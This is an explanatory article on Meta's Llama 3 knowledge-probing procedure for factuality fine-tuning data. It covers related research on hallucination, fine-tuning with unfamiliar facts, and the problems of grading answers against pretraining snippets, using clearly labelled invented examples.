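# Llama 3's knowledge-probing pipeline for factuality fine-tuning data

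## Meta's six-step procedure and the terms it uses

Meta uses "knowledge probing" to mean a way of making training examples that teach a language model to answer the factual questions it can answer from memory and decline the others. Meta described it in July 2024 in its paper on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, in a section on factuality (4.3.6) of less than a page. The procedure starts from a short piece of the text used to train the model. Llama 3 writes a question about that text and then answers the question several times. Llama 3 is then prompted to act as a judge and compare the answers with the text. If it consistently gives definite answers that are wrong, Llama 3 writes a reply that declines the question.

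Meta's procedure works on text alone. In other research on neural networks, a "probe" is usually a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, but Meta's procedure has no such classifier.

### The problem of confident wrong answers

Meta says it did this work because models "tend to be overconfident, even in domains where they have little knowledge". People still use them as sources of knowledge, which can spread misinformation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

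Their explanation has two parts. The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts about a person. A model fitted to ordinary text will still produce plausible dates for people who hardly appear in that text, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, then by their bound the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The second is that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while declining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Tuning models to do well on such tests therefore trains them to guess.

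Language models have continued to give confident wrong answers since Llama 3. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedging was also a poor guide to error, as 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

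Some current models are much better at declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Another equally common measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model attempted. The two rates can differ widely. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25% on the first measure and about 14% on the second.

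### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

The names in Meta's documents are confusing. Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 and released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It was still training models with more than 400 billion parameters and promised a research paper when training finished. Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July 2024. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented a new model with 405 billion parameters and upgraded versions of the two smaller ones.

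The research paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, carries the same July date. It is the Llama 3.1 report, since all its results are for Llama 3.1 models, which it calls "Llama 3" throughout for brevity. In the post-training chapter, which contains the factuality section, "Llama 3" means the 405-billion-parameter model unless otherwise noted.

The difference matters because the two releases used different training recipes. In April, Meta listed proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, among its post-training methods. By July, it had dropped that algorithm after finding that direct preference optimization needed less computing power for large models and performed better.

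### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which was 15.6 trillion tokens for the 405-billion-parameter model. A model acquires most of its knowledge about the world in this stage, as a by-product of learning to predict. A newly pretrained model can continue a passage of text, but it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

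Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Meta ran it in six rounds, each consisting of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a prompt and a chosen reply, and training raises the probability of each token in the reply. Meta computed the training error only on the reply, not on the prompt. For many prompts, the latest Llama model wrote between 10 and 30 candidate replies, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best. This technique is called rejection sampling. According to Meta, the vast majority of its SFT examples were synthetic, so having a model write its own factuality data was not unusual in this pipeline.

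Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score replies and then trains the language model to earn high scores. For a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y_w* and a rejected reply *y_l*, DPO minimizes

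$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy, normally the model as SFT left it. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Meta set to 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Since only the relative change counts, both replies can become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Meta guarded against this by adding a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for keeping the probability of the preferred reply itself high.

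### Hallucination and factuality

Meta writes that factuality can go beyond hallucinations, but that it took a "hallucination-first approach". It does not define "factuality" or "hallucination", and researchers disagree on what the two terms mean.

The older usage of "hallucination" comes from tasks such as summarization, where a system works from a source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, which means staying consistent with the source, and reserves factuality for agreement with knowledge of the world. A summary that adds a true detail missing from the original is unfaithful but still factual. This usage became harder to apply with chat models, because a user's question often comes with no source text. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), many writers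 then extended "hallucination" to cover any departure from fact, and some now use the two words interchangeably. Kalai and colleagues follow the newer usage and define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They also mention a rival definition, in which a hallucination is an output not grounded in the training data or the prompt.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for the rival definition in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They say that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find or open to dispute, whereas detecting a hallucination means comparing the output only with material the model had access to. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data and intrinsic if it conflicts with the prompt. Three of their examples, about the Summer Olympics as of December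 2024, show how hallucination differs from factuality.

| Answer | Consistent with the model's material? | True? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host | Yes | No, Paris hosted in 2024 | Factual error, no hallucination |
| A model names Cape Town as the latest host | No, Cape Town has never hosted | No | Extrinsic hallucination |
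| The prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars; asked what the document states, the model answers Paris | No, it contradicts the document | Yes | Intrinsic hallucination |

Meta's procedure is closest to this definition, although it was published nine months earlier, because it checks answers against a piece of the training data. An answer like Tokyo would pass if the training text supported it. "Hallucination-first" most naturally means that Meta wanted to reduce confident wrong answers, and did not try in this part of its work to teach the model new facts or update old ones. That fits the principle Meta cites in the same section, that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows". It also fits Bang and colleagues' general point that refusing to answer prevents a hallucination without adding to the model's knowledge.

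### The six steps

In paraphrase, the steps in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* are these:

1. Extract a snippet from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the snippet.
3. Sample responses to the question from Llama 3.
4. Score the correctness of the responses, with Llama 3 as the judge and the snippet as the reference.
5. Score the informativeness of the responses, again with Llama 3 as the judge.
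6. Where the responses are consistently informative and incorrect, have Llama 3 generate a refusal.

The paper contains no worked example. The lighthouse in the one below is invented, and so are its designer, the question and every answer.

Suppose step 1 yields this snippet: "The Orrin Point lighthouse went into service in October 1887. Margaret Teale designed it to replace a wooden tower that a storm had destroyed." Llama 3 trained on these sentences along with trillions of other tokens, and it may or may not be able to recall the facts in them.

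In step 2, Llama 3 receives the snippet with an instruction to write a factual question about it, and produces "In what year did the Orrin Point lighthouse go into service?" This is easy because the snippet is in its prompt. Meta says the whole technique takes advantage of Llama 3's "in-context abilities", meaning its skill at working with material in the prompt.

In step 3, Llama 3 gets the question without the snippet and has to answer from memory, which makes this a closed-book question. (Meta does not explicitly say that it withholds the snippet here, but if the model could see it, the step would test reading rather than knowledge.) A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and draws from them at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Suppose Llama 3 answers four times, a number chosen only for this example. The table gives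 the answers and their scores from the next two steps.

| Sampled answer | Correctness (step 4) | Informativeness (step 5) |
|---|---|---|
| "It went into service in 1872." | Incorrect | Informative |
| "1891." | Incorrect | Informative |
| "The lighthouse opened in 1872, after three years of construction." | Incorrect | Informative |
| "It began operating in 1869." | Incorrect | Informative |

The judge scores correctness by comparing each answer with the snippet. The snippet gives 1887 and none of the four answers does, so they all fail. "Correct" here means that an answer agrees with the snippet. If the snippet had the wrong year, an answer with the right year would fail.

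Meta does not define "informative," but in the plain sense of the word, an answer is informative if it makes a definite claim that addresses the question. All four answers are wrong, but each is informative because it names a year. "I'm not sure" would not be informative, and neither would a remark about how much lighthouses mattered to shipping.

The four answers are therefore consistently informative and incorrect, which meets the condition for step 6. Llama 3 then writes a refusal, such as "I don't know what year the Orrin Point lighthouse went into service." In this kind of refusal, a model says it doesn't know the answer, whereas in a safety refusal it declines a request because answering could do harm.

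The condition would have failed if two of the four answers had given 1887, because the model would not have been consistently wrong. It would also have failed if the model had admitted ignorance in all four, because those answers would not have been informative. The published steps specify an action only for the combination in the table.

Meta says the resulting data is meant to encourage the model to answer only questions it has knowledge about and to refuse those it is unsure about. Because pretraining text is not always correct or consistent, Meta also collected a limited set of labelled factuality data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

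## The principle that post-training should not add knowledge

Meta's stated principle is that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta does not argue for the principle but cites two papers in support of it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what happens when fine-tuning data contain facts a model lacks. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, worked on a chatbot that sounded sure of wrong answers. The argument behind the principle can be set out like this:

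1. A model acquires its facts mainly in pretraining, and fine-tuning is a poor way to add more.
2. Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks teaches it to assert things it does not know.
3. So fine-tuning targets should match what the model already knows.

The invented lighthouse illustrates the reasoning behind premise 2. Suppose a model has no trace of the lighthouse's opening date and a trainer fine-tunes it to answer "1887". The model cannot recall that answer, but across many such examples it can learn to name a plausible year whenever someone asks for one. Researchers had conjectured this for some time before Gekhman and colleagues tested it.

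### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To run the test, Gekhman and colleagues had to find out which facts a model already had. They used Google's PaLM 2-S before any fine-tuning and took closed-book questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into questions such as "Where is Paris located?" An answer counted as correct only if it matched the recorded answer exactly. This is strict, but 90 of the 100 rejected answers they inspected were wrong.

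Each prompt began with four example questions and answers to show the model the format. The choice of examples can change the answer, so the researchers drew ten different sets. With each set, they took one greedy answer, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

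| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

For example, "What is the capital of Toledo District?" is MaybeKnown because the greedy answer was Punta Gorda (correct) with some prompts and Belmopan with others. "Known" covers the top three categories, so a single correct answer in 170 is enough. The Unknown label held up well here, though that doesn't settle whether repeated sampling measures knowledge. Of the models later fine-tuned separately on each category, none got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

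### What learning new facts did to old ones

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other people, places and works, so the training data could not supply the answers. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it was mostly failing on questions the original model had the knowledge to answer. The researchers call these failures hallucinations, whether the model has lost the fact or still stores it but fails to produce it.

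The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). By then it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned all the examples, and its test accuracy had usually fallen.

| Training questions | Test accuracy when stopped at the peak | Test accuracy after 50 epochs |
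|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Half Known, half Unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |

When the training data was all Unknown, accuracy fell even on HighlyKnown test questions, which cover the best-known facts, from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

A simple linear formula described the results well, accounting for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

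$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. In a set that is half Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the drop in the last row of the table. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, but by at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds in the training data.

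These results support premise 1, since the model learned new facts slowly, and the part of premise 2 that says new facts do harm. But the harm depended on the model actually learning those facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the Unknown examples barely changed accuracy when training stopped at the peak, but improved it greatly after 50 epochs. A developer who stops early may therefore lose little accuracy by leaving unfamiliar facts in the data. Gekhman and colleagues warn that stopping early is harder with a mixture of many tasks, because each may have a different best stopping point.

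They also tried replacing the answer to every Unknown training question with "I don't know", which is close to step 6 of Meta's procedure. When half the training questions were Unknown, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%. Accuracy on the attempted questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs, so the refusals also seem to have prevented the damage from longer training.

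The experiment covers one model and very short answers. Gekhman and colleagues say their advice on filtering still needs testing on longer text, which makes up much of what a chat model writes.

### Why the best-known facts are not the best training data

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the highest accuracy in the table, although premise 3 seems to imply that a developer should train on the facts a model knows best. Compared with training on HighlyKnown facts, it raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely changed accuracy on HighlyKnown questions (98.4% against 98.7%). A training set with the natural mix of all four categories did about as well at its peak, with 43.5% overall, but fell to 41.8% after 50 epochs.

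In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model. It got about 15% to 17% of WeaklyKnown questions right before fine-tuning, but only 4% to 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. They suggest that such training favours facts that are easy to recall and makes the others harder to recall.

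The rule "match what the model knows" is too imprecise, because a dataset that contains nothing new to the model can still make it worse at recalling facts it only partly knows.

### Matching a chatbot's confidence to its accuracy

Mielke and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook (now Meta), studied a different problem: whether a chatbot's expressed confidence matches its accuracy. They asked BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, closed-book trivia questions. Human annotators judged whether each answer was correct and how sure it sounded. BlenderBot got only 4.8% of the questions right but answered almost 30% confidently, and 13.7% of those confident answers were correct.

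To fix this, they first trained a small network, the calibrator, which used BlenderBot's internal representations of the question and answer to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They then fine-tuned BlenderBot to restate its answer at a level of confidence set by a special token in the input. They chose the token using the calibrator's estimate, so the chatbot answered confidently if the estimate was above 0.375 and expressed doubt otherwise.

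The share of confident answers that were correct rose to 38.9%. Overall accuracy hardly moved (5.1%, not a statistically significant change), as one would expect from a method that adds no facts. But the chatbot was now rarely confident. Out of 3,793 test questions, confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, and confident answers that were correct fell from about 145 to 28. Asked what a frogmouth is, the original chatbot called it a kind of amphisbaenia (a legless reptile) that lives in fresh water. The new one replied that it wasn't sure but thought it was a freshwater fish. A frogmouth is a bird, so both answers are wrong, but the new chatbot at least warned the user that it might be.

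This supports the "know what it knows" half of Meta's principle. Training can bring the confidence a model expresses closer to its real chance of being right without teaching it new facts. However, a calibrator given only the question did almost as well as one also given the answer, so much of the signal may have come from which kinds of question are hard for the chatbot rather than whether it had a particular fact. Mielke and colleagues also did not test the effect of adding facts through fine-tuning, so of Meta's two citations, only Gekhman and colleagues support the "rather than add knowledge" half.

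### Training on a model's own text

If targets should match what a model knows, text the model wrote itself should make better training data than correct text from elsewhere. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests this on long answers, a case Gekhman and colleagues had left open. The experiments used three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each and covered biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms.

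The researchers fine-tuned each model either on reference text from Wikipedia ("gold" text) or on the model's own writing about the same topics. They split each text into individual claims and filtered them in one of two ways. The external filter kept claims that the reference text supported. The internal filter used a probe in the usual sense, unlike Meta's, to predict from the model's activations whether each claim was true. They then merged the remaining claims into new training text, keeping the number of claims equal across conditions. The table shows, for three of the nine combinations of model and subject, the percentage of claims in the fine-tuned models' answers that the reference text supported.

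| Fine-tuning data | Mistral, biographies | Llama 2, plots | Mistral, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 47.4 | 34.6 |
| Gold text | 54.9 | 25.8 | 56.8 |
| Gold text, internal filter | 66.9 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4 | 50.5 | 41.1 |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Own text, internal filter | 76.6 | 59.2 | 68.8 |

With the external filter, a model's own text beat gold text by 4 to 33 points across the nine combinations. The internal filter usually added a few points more, even though it let more false claims into the training data. For Llama 2 on plots, training on correct text was worse than no fine-tuning. This is good evidence for premise 3 and fits the explanation that unfamiliar claims cause the harm. The internal filter generally helped most with topics that appear rarely in a large web corpus, which the researchers used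 as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

The results do not show that a model's own text is good data in itself. When the researchers kept claims at random, the model's own text beat gold text in only six of the nine combinations. The gains also came with much shorter answers. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and the share of requests it declined rose from 1.2% to 29.3%.

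*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with the base version of Qwen 3 4B and 3,468 ordinary user prompts. Replacing the human-written replies with the model's own unfiltered text did not help. In biographies, 34.0% of claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after standard fine-tuning.

Their own method, Recall Rewrite, did better and is close to Meta's knowledge probe. For each claim in a human-written reply, a second model writes five questions, and the base model answers each question twice from memory. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

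Removing the rest, so that the targets matched the model's knowledge, raised the supported share of claims from 36.0% to 56.2% in biographies and from 76.6% to 84.2% in a test on a wider range of topics. But the fine-tuned model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims in them fell by about half. Most of the refusals were for people about whom the standard model made things up.

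### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues questioned whether the harm is inevitable. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts.

Their remedy is called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch and froze a copy of it as a "teacher". They then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for drifting away from the teacher:

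$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term of the loss is the usual error in predicting the training answer. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, with a weight λ set to 1. The frozen teacher plays a similar role to the reference model in DPO. The researchers also tried updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

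| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on held-out facts was about 85% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 95% after self-distillation. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning left Qwen 2.5's accuracy 7.4 points below the best seen in any run, while self-distillation left it 1.7 points below.

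These results weaken premise 1 because fine-tuning added thousands of new facts to the model, although the researchers checked this only with the questions used in training. They also weaken the step to premise 3, because if a developer can add facts with a loss of about two points, keeping them out is optional. Keeping them out is still sensible for Meta's factuality data, which was not meant to teach new facts.

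Another remedy, which needs no teacher, is to add a small amount of known material late in training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that this repaired much of the damage from fine-tuning on new facts. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a field of study, and taught a small model some of these facts through extra pretraining, so they knew exactly which ones it had seen. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute used new facts, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. When some of the questions used known facts, accuracy fell only gradually until new facts dominated. The overall share of new facts mattered less than whether any one kind of question used only new facts.

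Kaplan and colleagues also tested why the harm occurs. They taught Qwen 2.5 the countries of up to a million made-up places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. At a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. If the harm came only from the habit described in Premise 2, in which the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, both kinds should have done similar damage.

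They explain this as interference between similar entries in the model's memory. In their simplified account, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer *y* to an old question by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

η is the learning rate, *u_y* and *u_a* are the vectors for answer *y* and for the new fact's answer, and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures the overlap between the model's representations of the new and old subjects. Because "Bergadena" resembles a real city, learning that it is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. A random code overlaps little with Milan, so the push is weak.

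This is strong evidence that habit does not explain most of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence about the confident guessing that worried Meta, because the model could answer every held-out question before fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure whether learning new facts made the model more likely to invent answers to questions it had never been able to answer. Premise 2 could still hold for those questions, the kind for which Meta's procedure generates refusals.

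## The pretraining snippet as source of the question and standard of correctness

In step 2 of Meta's procedure, Llama 3 writes a question from a snippet, and in step 4 the judge checks the sampled answers against the same snippet. A snippet can suit one of these uses but not the other. For example, a clear sentence with a wrong date can produce a good question, but it is a poor reference for checking answers.

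### What the snippet provides as a source

Because the snippet comes from the pretraining data, Llama 3 has processed the fact at least once, so a wrong answer to a fair question suggests that the model failed to store or recall it. Outside researchers usually have to guess what a model was trained on. For their benchmark HalluLens, Bang and colleagues assumed that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia, and they used a page's importance in the network of links between pages as a stand-in for how often its content appears in training data. Meta could use the actual training text, although it does not disclose how it chose the snippets, how long they were or what sources they came from.

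The snippet also lets Meta do without human question writers, who are slow and expensive. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark for which financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, each taking about an hour to write and check. At that rate, 100,000 questions would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Those questions were hard and had long answers, so people could write simple factual ones faster, but a language model can write simple ones in bulk at little cost.

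### Questions that fail without the snippet

The model that answers in step 3 receives only the question, so the question has to make sense without the snippet. It also needs a single answer that the snippet contains and a judge can check. The invented snippet about the Orrin Point lighthouse, which gives its opening date (October 1887) and designer (Margaret Teale), illustrates how a question can fail these requirements.

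| Question | Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "Who designed the lighthouse?" | Not self-contained | The model cannot tell which lighthouse the question is about. It names the designer of another one and fails. |
| "Why did the Orrin Point lighthouse matter to the area?" | No single checkable answer | Many answers are defensible, and the judge has nothing definite to compare them with. |
| "How tall is the Orrin Point lighthouse?" | Answer not in the snippet | The judge has to fall back on its own knowledge, which may be no better than the answer. |

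The flaw in "Which lighthouse went into service in October 1887?" is harder to catch. The snippet gives one answer, but other lighthouses may have gone into service that month, so a model could correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong.

These failures can look like ignorance. If Llama 3 keeps naming designers of other lighthouses, its answers are definite but don't match the snippet, so the procedure could teach it to reply "I don't know" to a vague question. The useful reply would be to ask which lighthouse the user means.

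Meta does not describe any filter for bad questions. Its researchers described one for HalluLens, which is a useful model of good practice but not evidence of what Meta did for Llama 3. For HalluLens, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 5,000 questions from sections of Wikipedia pages. The prompt included the page's title and asked for a question about that subject, which helps because a section from the middle of a page may never name its subject. The question had to be objective and concise, and have only one answer, a word or phrase found in the passage.

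In a separate step, the model received the question with the passage and either answered it or marked it unanswerable. If it marked the question unanswerable, it had to write a new one. Bang and colleagues also dropped any question whose answer was longer than 10 words. One resulting question was "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?", which needs no further context.

Human annotators compared 250 of the generated answers with their passages and found 97.2% of them correct. This check does not show how many of the questions had only one right answer when facts outside the passage are considered, and the October 1887 question would pass every filter that relies on the passage alone.

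### Questions with the document in view

Meta made another set of questions from pretraining documents to train Llama 3 to handle long inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta split long documents into chunks of about 8,000 tokens and had an earlier version of Llama 3 write questions and answers about randomly chosen chunks. During training, the model received the whole document with the question.

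When the prompt includes the document, the model can answer the lighthouse question by finding "1887" in the text. That answer is a sound training target even if the model could never have recalled it. A refusal would be a bad target because the prompt contains the answer.

Without the document, the same question tests the model's memory. If the model had no usable memory of the date, training it to answer "1887" would be like training it on the Unknown facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, and a refusal would be a sensible target. The same sentence of pretraining text can therefore lead to one training example that calls for an answer and another that calls for a refusal.

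### Hard cases for "correct"

Checking an answer against the snippet works well when the snippet is true, current and complete on the point in question. The table gives five cases, again using invented facts, where this works less well.

| Case | Snippet | Llama 3's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False snippet | Gives 1887 as the opening year, but the true year is 1889 | 1889 | Incorrect |
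| Outdated snippet | A text from 2009 names the coastguard as the lighthouse's operator, but a charity took over in 2018 | The charity | Incorrect |
| Conflicting sources | One text gives 1887 and another gives 1888 | 1888 | Depends on which text Meta drew |
| True answer missing from the snippet | Names Teale as the designer but omits the engineer who designed it with her | The engineer | Probably incorrect |
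| Partly right answer | October 1887 | "The spring of 1887" | Depends on how strict the judge is |

If the snippet contains the wrong year, a model that has learned the right one from better sources will answer correctly every time but be marked wrong, and the procedure may then teach it to decline a question it can answer. A model that repeats the false year will pass, and Meta's check cannot detect the error.

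Even well-edited text contains many such problems. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of the encyclopedia's facts contradict another fact in it. This figure differs from an error rate because one side of a contradiction may be right, and because it excludes false statements that nothing else contradicts.

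In a larger collection of contradictions they assembled, 54.7% were disagreements about numbers. Of those, 42% were off by one, often in dates or years. This is awkward for a method like Meta's, because a year is the kind of short, definite answer that makes a question easy to grade.

The same answer can pass or fail depending on where the snippet comes from. In an example from Semnani and colleagues, François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the creation of the title to 1492, the year of his birth. If Llama 3 answers 1515, it passes when the snippet comes from a text with the right date and fails when the snippet comes from the table. Datasets that researchers use as answer keys have the same problem. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of examples in AmbigQA, whose questions should each have a single answer in Wikipedia, contradict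 something else in the encyclopedia.

Meta's test resembles Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination but is stricter. They do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, while Meta, according to its published steps, compares an answer with only one snippet.

Outdated snippets cause trouble mainly when the question is in the present tense. Naming the year, as in "Who ran the Orrin Point lighthouse in 2009?", would avoid the problem, but Llama 3 can add the year only if the snippet shows when it was written. Another solution is to ask only questions whose answers should stay the same over time, as OpenAI does in SimpleQA, its benchmark of short factual questions.

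The judge needs a rule for answers that are true but not mentioned in the snippet. The HalluLens judge can label an answer "unverifiable", which the benchmark counts as a hallucination because every question has an answer in its source. This is reasonable for answers of a word or two but less so for long ones. In a second test, Llama 3.1 405B checked single claims from long answers against five retrieved Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on only 76.8% of 500 claims. For 15.4% of the claims, the search had missed relevant evidence that the annotators could find in Wikipedia, and for another 5% Wikipedia had no evidence either way. A single snippet covers far less than five passages. Meta does not say how long Llama 3's answers in step 3 were, but if they were full paragraphs, the snippet would not have covered most of what they said.

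Grading also requires a rule for partly right answers, and these rules vary. The guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) count "December" as incorrect when the full answer is "December 20", but allow extra detail as long as it is true. The HalluLens prompt accepts a number that rounds to the right one.

Language models can be stricter than people when grading answers against a reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge given the official answers to a set of legal questions agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, often because they left out some detail, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which people had rejected. A similarly strict judge in Meta's procedure would count vague but true answers as failures, and refusals would replace some of them in the fine-tuning data.

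### The labelled set on sensitive topics

To address errors in the pretraining data, Meta used a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics. "Labelled" suggests that someone decided the right reply without relying on a snippet. Meta does not disclose the topics, the number of examples, who labelled them, or what a label contained.

It makes sense to spend human effort where the pretraining data repeats false claims, because catching them requires a source of truth outside that data. Suppose thousands of web pages repeat a false claim about a vaccine. Llama 3 may have learned the claim from them, and a snippet from one of those pages would contain the same claim, so the knowledge probe would not flag the error.

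However, the labelled set leaves out most of the hard cases, such as the opening year of a lighthouse or the title of a French duke, because they are not sensitive topics. Incomplete snippets and partly right answers cause problems on any topic, even when every word of the snippet is true. Meta also does not say that it kept sensitive topics out of the knowledge probe, so the two datasets could train the model to respond to similar questions in conflicting ways.

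A developer could reduce the problem by taking snippets only from better sources, as Bang and colleagues did with a collection of 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality. Checking each snippet against the rest of the training data would catch more but is difficult to automate. The best system that Semnani and colleagues tested for finding contradictions scored 75.1%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%.

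### Why a model can grade a question it cannot answer

Llama 3 can grade answers to a question it has just got wrong because grading doesn't require it to recall 1887 from memory, as answering does. The grading prompt contains "October 1887", so the model only has to recognize that "1872" doesn't match.

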